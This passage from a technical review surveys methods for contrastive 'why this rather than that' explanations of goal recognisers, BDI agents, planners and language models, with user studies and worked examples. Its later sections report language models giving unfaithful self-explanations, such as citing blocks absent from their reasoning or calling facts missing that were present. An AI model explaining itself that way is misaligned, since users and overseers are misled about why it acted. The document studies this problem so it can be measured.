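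A positive difference is a reason for the AI's choice, and a negative one is a reason for the foil. The explanation leaves out considerations on which the two exercises are equal, just as the grid explanation leaves out the first four moves when the foil is g1.

This formula contains only the AI's weights. The human model selects the foil but does not affect the reasons. The system therefore predicts what a person would choose, but not why. Someone might choose resistance training because they overlooked flexibility, or because they believe lifting weights improves it, and the contrast module would find the same differences in either case.

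The prediction is also fairly rough. Given two exercises, the human model correctly predicted which one a person preferred 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate check on 50 new characters, it chose the same exercise as the expert's model for 60% of them. A foil has to differ from the fact, so when the two models agree, the system uses the human model's second choice. The foil is therefore better described as the most likely human mistake, since the most likely human choice may match the expert's.

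### The experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people online and analysed the results of 628. The participants first chose exercises for five characters on their own. They then did 14 more, with AI support in four of the five groups, and a final five on their own. The simulated AI gave the right answer for 10 of the 14 characters. For the other four, it gave a wrong answer that people were likely to choose.

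One group had no AI support, and another saw the AI's suggestion with a plain explanation. Two groups saw contrastive explanations before making their choice, one with a predicted foil and the other with a random one. The last group chose first, then saw an explanation that used their own choice as the foil. (If they had already agreed with the AI, they got a plain explanation.)

The main measure was the score on the last five characters, adjusted for the score on the first five. It shows how well people could do the task once the AI was gone. The researchers also measured accuracy on the middle 14 and overreliance, which is how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

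| Group | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Plain explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Own choice as foil | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen explanations with a predicted foil did significantly better afterwards than those who had seen plain ones. The difference was eight percentage points, which is less than half a question on a five-question test, but it came after only 14 examples. While the AI was helping, the predicted-foil group chose correctly 56% of the time and the plain group 58%, which was not a significant difference.

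It is less clear that the benefit came from predicting the foil. The predicted foil beat the random one by six points, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a fairly sensible choice for the character, which may have narrowed the gap. The last group, whose explanations used the user's actual choice as the foil, scored 43%, which was not significantly better than plain explanations. This result is harder to explain, because the actual choice should be the perfect foil if the aim is to address the user's own alternative. Perhaps people learn less from an explanation that comes after they have made up their minds, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the timing from that of the foil.

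The study also had no group whose foil was the AI's own second choice. That comparison would have been useful because the predicted foil matched the AI's second choice about 63% of the time. Using the second choice, which requires no model of the user, might have worked nearly as well.

The contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the foil was usually an even worse option, so participants were comparing two wrong answers and tended to choose the better one, which was the AI's.

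### Would this work for inferred goals?

The benefit appeared later, when people worked without the AI. The equivalent in goal recognition would be an officer who reads vessels' movements better after seeing explanations of earlier cases. That would be valuable for training and for days when the system is down. But an officer making an immediate decision about a vessel needs that decision to be more accurate, and the experiment found no such improvement.

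Predicting the user's view is also harder in goal recognition than in the exercise task, where participants all read the same description and chose from the same seven options. Two people watching a vessel may have seen different parts of its voyage and may be considering different goals it could have. To predict what a user believes, a system would need to know which goals they consider possible, how likely each seemed to them at the start, which actions they have seen, and how they interpret a detour.

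Predicting the foil may not be enough, as the grid shows. Suppose a user has seen all eight moves and reasons exactly as Mirroring does, but initially thought g1 was three times as likely as either other goal. They would now give g1 a probability of 41% and g2 32%. A good model of this user would predict g1 as the foil, and the explanation would cite the fifth move. But the user has already counted that move against g1. They disagree with the system only about the starting probabilities, and no observed action can explain that. The system would have to model how the user arrived at g1, which Buçinca and colleagues' contrast module does not do.

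A different user might favour g1 because they stopped watching after the fourth move, so they need to hear about the fifth. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) similarly proposes that household AI systems choose the facts the user is least likely to know or agree with. A recogniser could do this if it recorded which observations each user had seen, which might be easier than predicting their opinions.

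A model of the average observer seems feasible, because people's mistakes about goals are not entirely random. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants read explanations of an AI agent's decisions and tried to identify its goal. With one type of explanation, they consistently mistook one goal for another. Suitable data may already exist. Alshehri and colleagues had their Sokoban participants rate the likelihood of each goal. The ratings were meant only to get participants thinking, but they far outnumber the 100 choices used to build Buçinca and colleagues' human model.

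An average may still be a poor guide to a particular officer. Buçinca and colleagues found that people's choices varied a good deal even in their simple task, and they suggest building a model for each user. A patrol officer with years of recorded decisions might provide enough data for such a model, but a new recruit would not, even though recruits probably have the most to learn.

### When the prediction is wrong

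If the system wrongly predicts that the user has g3 in mind, it will cite the eighth move, and a user who suspects g1 will learn nothing about g1. This does little harm if the explanation names its foil. "It went up at cell 26, whereas for g3 it would have gone right" is clearly about g3, so the user can ask about g1 instead. If the answer is only "because it went up at cell 26", the user may think that move is the system's only evidence.

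Naming a foil also risks putting an idea into the user's head. For example, an officer who reads that a vessel is probably not smuggling may start to wonder whether it is. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants who rejected the AI's suggestion were more likely to choose the foil if the explanation had mentioned it. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones. The wording may have contributed, since the screen presented the foil as what "many people" would choose, even when the system had picked it at random.

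A badly chosen foil is more dangerous when the inference is wrong. Suppose a vessel is heading for port A, but the recogniser infers port B and contrasts it with port C. B may be more likely than C, but the explanation may lead the officer to choose between those two without considering A.

Letting users choose the foil would avoid most of these problems. Buçinca and colleagues are wary of asking users to choose, because participants who had to choose first felt less competent and less free in their decisions than those given predicted foils. But the participants who chose first had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and were then told why theirs was worse. A recogniser could show its answer first, explain it against the closest rival, and let the user click on any other goal in the list for an explanation against that goal. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this arrangement,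 which requires much less of the user.

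## How can an agent explain its own choice against an alternative?

Unlike a recogniser, an agent whose developers wrote its goals into its program can answer questions about its actions without inferring a goal. A robot that fetched coffee from the kitchen, for example, can keep a record of its goal, the options it had and the facts it checked. That record usually contains far more than the user wants to hear, so the agent has to select the relevant reasons. The foil, the alternative the user asks about, helps it do this.

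### Goals written as a tree

Many such agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, desires are the outcomes it is meant to bring about, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. According to the review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), such an agent typically logs its mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects the logged beliefs and goals that explain a given action.

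Winikoff makes the selection with a goal-plan tree, which has the main goal at the top and actions at the ends of its branches. At an AND node the agent carries out every branch below, and at an OR node it chooses one. A branch may have a condition that must hold before the agent can take it, and an action may have its own preconditions.

In Winikoff's running example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

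- The kitchen has free but poor coffee. The agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's.
- Ann's office has decent free coffee, but Ann has to be there.
- The shop has good coffee, which costs money.

In the kitchen branch, the agent gets a card, goes to the kitchen, and gets the coffee, in that order. Getting a card involves another choice, between its own card and a colleague's. On the day in question, Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent gets its own card and then gets coffee from the kitchen.

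### From six reasons to two

The plain question is "why did you get your own card?" To answer it, the method collects three kinds of reason from the tree:

- **Desires** are the goals above the action. The method leaves out OR nodes, because "I want kitchen coffee" already tells the user that the agent wants coffee.
- **Beliefs** are the conditions that made the action possible, including the preconditions of earlier actions, and the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
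- **Preferences**, which Winikoff calls valuings, cover the options that were available but not chosen. The method records that the agent preferred its actual choice to each of them.

This gives six reasons. If the user asks "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two remain.

| Reason for getting its own card | Foil: get a colleague's card | Foil: go to the shop |
|---|---|---|
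| It wants kitchen coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| A staff card is available | Dropped | Kept |
| Ann is not in her office | Dropped | Kept |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| It has its own card | Kept | Kept |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |

Winikoff describes the contrastive question as a filter. The method finds the lowest node in the tree that has both the fact and the foil beneath it, where the two courses of action diverge. For the two cards, this node is the choice of card. Reasons from higher up the tree apply equally to both cards, so the method drops them, much as Lipton's Difference Condition rules out causes that the fact and the foil share. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming that the user did not object to those.

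The last column of the table applies Winikoff's published definition to a foil that he does not work through. The filter removes nothing here, because it drops only reasons above the point where the two options split, and the kitchen and the shop split at the top of the tree. Some of the reasons it keeps have little to do with why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop. Ann's absence rules out only her office, and the preference between the two cards matters only once the agent has decided on the kitchen. A stricter filter could ignore Ann's office and the later choice of card. That would leave little more than the availability of a staff card and the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

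The method infers preferences from the choice itself: it assumes the agent preferred what it chose to any other available option. An agent that picked a card at random would still report that it preferred that card. Even when the preference is real, the answer doesn't give the reason for it. Winikoff notes that developers can add the values behind each option to the tree, so that the agent could say, for instance, that it chose the kitchen because the coffee there is free.

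### Foils the agent could have chosen

Intuitively, a valid foil is something the agent could have done instead of what it did. Checking this exactly would require searching through possible runs of the program, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The fact and the foil must be on different branches of an OR node, and each must be a possible first action on its branch.

The agent's choice to get its own card therefore has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. A foil can be valid even if its condition failed. For example, it is sensible to ask "why didn't you go to Ann's office?", and the agent can answer that Ann was out.

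If the user doesn't name a foil, the method combines the answers for all valid foils, so it leaves out a reason only if that reason is irrelevant to every foil. In the coffee example, it leaves out none of the six reasons, because all of them are relevant to one foil, the shop.

Under this test, going to the kitchen has no valid foils because it is the second action on its branch. With no answers about foils to combine, the explanation is empty. The agent would have to give the plain answer instead, or direct the user to the earlier step at which it chose the kitchen.

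An unsuitable foil can also remove the reason the user needed. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot making pancakes flips one with a spatula. The foil is throwing the pancake in the air to flip it, so the contrastive answer is only that the robot has a spatula. The filter drops the fact that the first side was ready, because that was equally a reason to throw the pancake. A user who wondered why the robot didn't wait would not find out, and Winikoff suggests that such a mismatch may be why people in his experiment preferred the plain answer here. In another scenario, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The foil is charging the battery, so the answer is that the drone was not yet at the station, and it omits the low battery.

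### How much shorter the answers get

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than plain ones by generating 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and up to five levels. For every action and each of its valid foils, he counted the reasons in both explanations. The median length of the contrastive explanation stopped growing once the plain one had more than about ten reasons. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for trees that control a lift or plan deliveries.

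This is probably because long plain explanations tend to come from actions deep in the tree or late in a run, which have many goals above them or many earlier actions whose preconditions count as reasons. The filter is good at removing such reasons, so it should shorten explanations most in complicated programs, where users need this most.

The figures are for one foil at a time. They don't cover the combined answers given when the user names no foil, which the coffee example suggests could be much longer. The count also doesn't measure whether the remaining reasons are the right ones, so the spatula answer counts as a success.

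### Planning again with the foil included

A goal-plan tree lists the alternatives in advance, but a planner has no such list because it builds each plan out of individual actions. To explain why the planner left an action out, someone has to find out what a plan with that action would look like.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, do this in four steps:

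1. The user asks a question about the plan, such as "why not do B?"
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must include B", and adds it to the planning problem.
3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. The system checks the new plan against the original model, then shows the two plans side by side with the differences highlighted.

To require action B in the plan, the system creates a new fact, "B has been done", which only B can make true, and adds it to the goal. The planner then has to include B, without any change to the planner itself. To forbid B, the system instead adds "B has not been done" to the goal, which B would make false.

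Their running example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry, and six shelves arranged in a ring. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can unload a pallet there, and it can't do so while carrying a pallet. Two robots can't occupy the same shelf. In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and moves out of the way, while Jerry carries both pallets. A plan's cost is the time it takes, in minutes.

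| Question about the plan | Constraint | Cost of the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| None (original plan) | None | 20.0 |
| Why doesn't Tom load the second pallet? | Tom must load it | 23.5 |
| Why does Tom go on to shelf 2? | Tom must not go from shelf 1 to shelf 2 | 23.5 |
| Why doesn't Tom set up shelf 4? | Tom must set it up | 23.0 |
| Why does Tom set up shelf 6 rather than load the second pallet at that moment? | Tom must load it then | No plan exists |

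The question about shelf 2 shows the method at its best. Tom's trip there keeps him from blocking shelf 1, though it looks pointless because he has no work to do at shelf 2. If he skipped it, Jerry couldn't deliver the second pallet. Tom would have to deliver it instead, and the whole job would take three and a half minutes longer.

Tom does not pick up a pallet because Jerry is already carrying one and no shelf is ready. If both robots were carrying pallets, neither could set up a shelf, so neither could ever unload.

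### A cost is not yet a reason

For the question about the second pallet, the comparison shows that Tom's help would add three and a half minutes, but the user has to work out why. In the published schedule, the delay occurs because Jerry, with the first pallet, has to wait at shelf 5 until Tom has cleared shelf 6. A user could easily miss this in a list of thirteen timed actions.

Forcing an action into a plan can also produce a silly plan. When the planner has to include Tom setting up shelf 4, he takes a detour to set it up and then carries on as before, and nobody uses the shelf. The detour adds three minutes, but this doesn't show whether a sensible plan could use shelf 4. Krarup and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring the new action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which takes 29 minutes, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. The action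 now technically contributes to the delivery, but the plan would still work if Tom skipped shelf 4 altogether.

The result also depends on the planner. If it finds a poor plan for the user's suggestion, the suggestion will look worse than it is. If it finds no plan, the suggestion may be impossible or the planner may have run out of time. Unlike filtering a tree for the reasons behind a choice, replanning can also show that the user was right, because the new plan is sometimes better than the original.

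Krarup and colleagues let users keep adding constraints, so a user who is disappointed by an answer can ask a more precise question. They had first collected 168 questions from 15 people who watched plans being carried out in three settings. Of these, 151 fitted their contrastive categories, but in almost half of the 151, people asked why an action was used "rather than not being used". Like "why P rather than not P?", this adds little to the plain question. In only 35 did people name a different action that the planner could have used at that point.

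### Turning the comparison into an explanation

More recent work tries to give the user a reason instead of two plans to compare. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that has received a vague request, such as to bring a drink, and has a plan for each available drink. The system compares the plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and uses logical rules to decide which is better. It then produces a text that covers only the differences between the plans. Developers can add other properties to the comparison, such as the robot's share of the work.

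A system can also explain its choice by naming a rule that the alternative would break. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses a program that draws up hospital rotas and receives penalties for breaking rules. The penalty is seven points for leaving one nurse on a night shift that needs three, and three points for splitting a nurse's two days off. To explain a decision, the system checks what would have happened otherwise and reports the undesirable result, such as an understaffed shift. This is easier to understand than a difference in total penalties, but it works only if someone has written down the relevant rule.

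*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains the choices of a ship's collision-avoidance planner. The planner simulates many candidate routes and gives each a total cost, which is the sum of separate terms such as collision risk, compliance with the rules of navigation, and deviation from the planned course. The system compares the proposed route with either the ship's original route or the lowest-cost candidate that has a particular feature, such as a turn to port or a lower speed. Both alternatives are already among the candidates, so the system doesn't need to replan. It identifies the cost term on which the proposed route improves most on the alternative, and translates it into something a navigator would recognise. For collision risk, this is the closest distance at which the ships would pass. The system also simulates the voyage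 ahead, so that the supervisor gets the explanation before the ship has to turn.

Naming only the largest advantage keeps the explanation short but leaves out the disadvantages. Suppose the proposed route scores 2 for collision risk and 5 for deviation, while the alternative scores 9 and 1. Lower scores are better, so the proposed route wins with a total of 7 against 10. An officer deciding whether to overrule the system would learn that the proposed route keeps a safer distance, but would also want to know that it strays further from the course.

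The candidate list also limits what an agent can explain. When Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers a difficult encounter with two other vessels, three rejected the proposed manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other ships and then use a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. The planner's options did not include a radio call, so comparing its routes could not have explained why the officers' plan was worse.

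For robots controlled by behaviour trees, *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* describes a method that searches for changes in the robot's situation instead of alternative plans. It builds a causal model from the tree and knowledge about the robot's surroundings, then looks for changes that would have produced the foil. In one example, a robot running a memory exercise ends the task after a wrong answer, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The robot explains that the user's frustration level was 0.8 and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. This gives the caregiver the exact threshold, which a list of reasons or a second plan would not, but the caregiver still can't tell from it whether the threshold is sensible or whether the robot measured the frustration correctly.

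### Known reasons and inferred goals

Filtering, replanning and XGR's weighing of evidence all use a foil to narrow down an answer, but they start from different information.

| Construction | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering known reasons | A goal-plan tree and a record of which conditions held | It can report a preference where the choice was arbitrary, keep irrelevant reasons, or drop a useful one because the foil is unsuitable. |
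| Replanning | The agent's goal, a domain model and a planner | It can show a cost without its cause, include the foil to no purpose, or make the foil look bad because the planner did badly. |
| Weighing evidence | The probability of each candidate goal after each action | It can cite the wrong action, and the inferred goal may itself be wrong. |

The first two start from a known goal. If the explanation uses the same tree or model that controlled the agent, it can't be wrong about what the agent was trying to do. XGR has no such guarantee, because the recogniser had to infer the agent's goal. Winikoff suggests extending his method to other kinds of agent by modelling their observed behaviour and attributing beliefs and intentions to them. An observer could then filter reasons in the same way, but those reasons would also be guesses.

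XGR finds its counterfactual action by replacing the goal and using a planner to work out which action would follow, whereas Krarup and colleagues keep the goal and replace the action.

An agent and a goal recogniser can explain the same move quite differently. Suppose the agent on the grid is heading for g2 and is asked why it went right at cell 23 instead of up. If the grid has no walls, replanning with a move up gives a route of nine moves, exactly as long as the best route that goes right, so the agent had no reason to prefer either. An explanation built from a goal-plan tree with both options would still include a preference for going right. For the recogniser, though, the move right is the best evidence that the agent is heading for g2 rather than g1.

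## How are contrastive explanations built for neural networks and language models?

A goal-plan tree lists an agent's goals and options in a form that people can read, but a neural network has no such list. It converts its input into long lists of numbers called activations, passes them through many layers, and produces a score for each possible output. A network that classifies vessels may have three outputs, while a language model has one for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. Any explanation of a network's conclusion has to be built from the input, the activations and the scores.

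### Explaining the difference between two scores

Attribution methods give each word of the input a number that measures its influence on the output. The simplest is erasure, which deletes a word, runs the network again and records how much the output's score falls.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) showed why plain attribution is not very informative for language models. Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". Plain attribution usually attributes a prediction mostly to the word just before it, here "from". This is correct, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

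They therefore explained the difference between two scores. Let q(y | x) be the score of output y for input x, and let x₋ᵢ be the input without word i. The contrastive erasure score of word i is:

S*(i) = [q(fact | x) − q(fact | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x₋ᵢ)]

The first bracket is the plain erasure score, and the second is the same score for the foil. The explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

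In an invented example, a recogniser for a fisheries patrol reads the report "vessel slowed inside the closed area" and infers illegal fishing. The foil is lawful fishing.

| Input | Score of illegal fishing | Score of lawful fishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Without "slowed" | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Without "inside" | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

In the plain explanation, "slowed" is the main reason, because it adds 3.0 to the illegal fishing score while "inside" adds only 1.5. But "slowed" also adds 3.0 to the lawful fishing score, so its contrastive score is zero. "Inside" raises the illegal fishing score by 1.5 and lowers the lawful fishing score by 1.0, so its contrastive score is 2.5. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities so that the difference between two scores equals the log odds. The 2.5 is therefore a change in log odds, much like the evidence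 added by a move on the grid.

A positive contrastive score doesn't always indicate a reason for the fact. A word that lowered the model's score for illegal fishing by 1 and its score for lawful fishing by 3 would have a contrastive score of 2, even though it counts against both.

Erasure requires a separate run for every word. Yin and Neubig also used a faster approximation based on the gradient, which measures how much the score difference would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly:

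g*(i) = ∇ᵢ [q(fact | x) − q(foil | x)]

Multiplying this by the word's embedding gives a positive or negative score. One backward pass through the network is enough to score every word.

To check the results, they used sentences in which grammar determines which word should matter. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, "Katherine" is the reason for "herself" rather than "himself". In both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model, contrastive attributions generally matched these words better than plain ones did. Some plain attributions did no better than random numbers.

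They also found that similar foils tend to have similar explanations. When the fact was "he", GPT-2 used much the same input words to rule out the foils "she", "her" and "herself". A recogniser with 20 candidate goals might shorten its answers by grouping the goals that the same action ruled out and giving one explanation for each group.

### The direction that separates two answers

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the contrast to the activations instead of the input. Many classifiers end by summarising the input as a list of numbers, h. Each output has its own list of weights, w, and its score is w · h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). The network prefers the fact to the foil when u · h is positive, where

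u = w_fact − w_foil

The method keeps only the part of h that lies along u:

projection of h = [(u · h) / (u · u)] u

Suppose h is (3, 2), with the first number standing for low speed and the second for being inside the closed area. (Real activations are rarely this tidy.) The weights are (2, 1) for illegal fishing and (2, −1) for lawful fishing, so the scores are 8 and 4. Then u is (0, 2), and the projection of h is also (0, 2). Low speed has dropped out because both outputs give it the same weight. The scores are now 2 and −2, and the difference is still 4. (Jacovi and colleagues write that discarding the shared part doesn't influence the two scores. Strictly, it can change both, but by the same amount.)

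The projection reduces h to a position on a line, so it doesn't name a reason by itself. To find one, Jacovi and colleagues remove a word or concept from the input or its representation and measure how far this reduces the fact's share of the probability:

p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil)

The projection leaves out all the other outputs, just as rescaling the probabilities of g1 and g2 leaves out g3. Each goal's share of the rescaled probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, which the projection preserves. At the last layer, projecting and subtracting scores therefore make the same comparison.

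The measure can also start from a feature and find the foil it counts against. Jacovi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Such models tend to answer "follows" when the sentences share many words. Removing the information about this overlap reduced the share of "follows" by 0.43 when the foil was "neither", but by less than 0.01 when the foil was "contradicts". The overlap was therefore a reason against "neither". In goal recognition, this would help a user who has noticed an odd action and wants to know which goal it ruled out.

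More recent research also looks for inferred goals along directions in the activations. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, to detect what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish. This worked in six language models, even when the message never stated the goal, but three of the models failed to act on it in their replies. A probe can show that the information is present without showing that the model used it, so a goal found this way may not be the reason for the model's answer.

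### What this explains in newer models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used score differences to study why models from the Qwen3 family wrote a wrong token rather than a right one. They divided the score difference among the input tokens by tracing it back through the layers, a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation.

In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then ranked a comma above "and" as the next token. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma as it should have, whereas in the 4-billion-parameter version it clearly did.

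The first difficulty was finding a suitable foil. Tan and colleagues required a token that would put the model back on a correct course if it replaced the wrong one. They found one for about a fifth of the 926 failures, with the share ranging from 17% to 41% across benchmarks. A recogniser that chooses from a list of goals largely avoids this problem because its foils are already on the list.

When there was a usable pair, the attributions showed a recognisable cause in most cases on three of the four benchmarks, those for following instructions, acting as an agent, and programming. On average, hiding about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to change the prediction, which is good evidence that those tokens mattered. The method did much worse on mathematics. For example, it could not explain why a model had continued a calculation with a 0 instead of a 1.

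Attribution is also harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a recogniser writes "the agent seems to be heading for g2" and then answers g2. Attribution for that final token may credit the model's own sentence instead of any observed move. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a result as if it showed only the prompt's influence. Finding out which observations mattered would require tracing their influence through the reasoning as well.

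### Editing the input until the answer changes

Gradients and projections require access to the inside of a network, which outsiders don't have for most of the leading commercial models. Input editing only requires sending prompts and reading the responses. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, set it up as a search for the smallest sufficient edit:

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

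Here x₀ is the original prompt, x is an edited prompt, and LLM(x) is the model's response to x. The function f counts the edits, and g measures how much the new response differs from the old one in a way the user cares about, such as contradicting it. The threshold δ sets how large that difference must be.

The simpler of their two algorithms works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into pieces of one to three words.
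2. Blank out one piece and have a second language model fill the gap. Do this for each piece in turn.
3. Send each edited prompt to the model under study and score the response.
4. If no response reaches the threshold, keep the best edit and repeat with the remaining pieces.

The other algorithm, CELL, limits the number of calls to the model, which matters for long documents. In one example, a model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by suggesting that political trends are complex. It gave the opposite answer when the question was only about conservatism.

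CELL did not always find such an edit. With two-word pieces, it obtained a contradictory response for 71% of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and 79% of prompts to Llama 3.1 70B, after changing about a quarter of the words.

These are counterfactual explanations, even though Luss and colleagues call them contrastive. The foil is any response that contradicts the original, so an answer to "why not g1?" would need a scoring function that accepts only g1. The filled-in words can also affect the response. If "inside" becomes "far from", the new response may be due to "far from" rather than to the loss of "inside".

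A simpler option is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. Luss and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, and its edits produced a contradictory response 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL in the same test.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model made a prediction from a description, such as whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and then edited the description to reverse its prediction. The researchers gave the edited description to the same model in a fresh conversation. They had also collected the model's predictions for every possible description, so they knew the smallest edit that would have worked.

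The edits by o3 always changed its prediction, but they were much larger than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When the seven models were asked for the smallest sufficient edit, their average success rate on a task about people's incomes fell from 97% to 36%, mostly because the edits were now too small.

A recogniser with the same weakness might give an officer a true but useless explanation, that it would have inferred a lawful voyage if the vessel had behaved differently in every respect. Worse, the explanation might name a small change of course that would not have affected the recogniser's answer, and the officer might believe it. Newer models may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task.

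### When a model writes its own reasons

A language model that infers a goal can also explain its inference in ordinary sentences, but in tests by Gusmão and colleagues, these explanations didn't always match the model's scores. In one block-stacking problem, GPT-4o named a block as relevant but ignored it in its scores. In another, it justified its top score by citing two blocks that appeared neither in the observed actions nor elsewhere in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 was more careful. It once worked out from two observed actions that block P must be on block A, and correctly chose the only candidate goal that included this fact. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors or successes are.

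The models also tended to neglect candidate goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first. If a model infers g2 partly because g2 is listed first, an explanation that cites only the agent's moves leaves out one of the causes. Shuffling the list and asking again would expose the effect of the order.

A language model can explain an inference fluently even when the inference is wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) trained a small language model to infer people's intentions from their actions and explain its answers. Every explanation mentioned the intention the model had inferred, but that intention was correct only 30% of the time, compared with 78% for a system designed for the task. The wording closely matched the reference explanations, which came from a template the model had been trained to reproduce.

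*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic check. Suppose a model is told that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and is asked whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. The model chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is added. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention that Jordan acted secretly. If the added word doesn't change the answer, the explanation should leave it out.

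Over many such pairs, they calculate the correlation between whether the added word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned that word. A model that always or never mentions the word scores zero. The test data included questions about everyday social situations.

Before any special training, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored close to zero, meaning their explanations gave almost no indication of whether the added word had changed the answer. Training that rewarded them for mentioning a word only when it had changed the answer raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.40. Separate training taught the models to predict whether a word had changed their answer, but that skill didn't seem to carry over to their explanations, which still tended to be generic and leave the word out.

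The improvement may be somewhat overstated. Cheah and colleagues determined which words mattered before training and did not check again as the models changed. Both models are also small by current standards. More generally, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

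In all this work, the inferred goals belong to people or simulated agents. We found no published method that both infers an AI system's goals from its behaviour and explains the inference. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a related problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, but they derive theoretical limits on how well behaviour can be predicted.

### Testing a why-not answer

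A why-not answer is easier to test than most explanations because it often names something that was missing. If a model rejected an option because a fact was absent, a researcher can add the fact and ask again. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) did this with six open models. Each model answered a question by choosing among several people or films with short profiles, then named an option it had ruled out and what that option's profile lacked.

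In one example, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010. This was false, but the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. The model then chose that film and cited the new sentence as its reason. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its choice.

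The overall results were much less clear. In one group of three models with four options per question, the missing fact moved the model to the rejected option in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7 cases. The difference is significant, but there were about 380 cases in total, so supplying the fact identified as missing seldom changed the model's choice. The result did not replicate in another group of three models, or when the first group had six options to choose from.

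The most reliable effect was unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, an irrelevant sentence was more likely to change the model's choice when Rastogi added it to the option the model had rejected than to one the model hadn't mentioned. Without that comparison, some of this effect could have looked like evidence that the model's reasons were genuine.

In a pilot study, the reasons for about 32% of the specific rejections were false, because the fact that the model called missing was already in the profile.

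The reason a model gives may be true even if its choice stays the same, since other reasons may also have supported that choice. A switch doesn't prove the reason was true either, because the new sentence may have changed the choice through factors that played no part in the original decision. The test is still more informative than judging whether the explanation sounds sensible.

The same approach could test why-not answers about goals. Suppose a language model watches the first five moves on the grid and explains that the goal is not g1 because the agent went right at cell 23 instead of up. Changing that move to "up" and asking again would test the reason. On an open grid, Mirroring would assign these probabilities:

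| Fifth move | g1 | g2 | g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from 23 to 24 (observed) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Up, from 23 to 14 (edited) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

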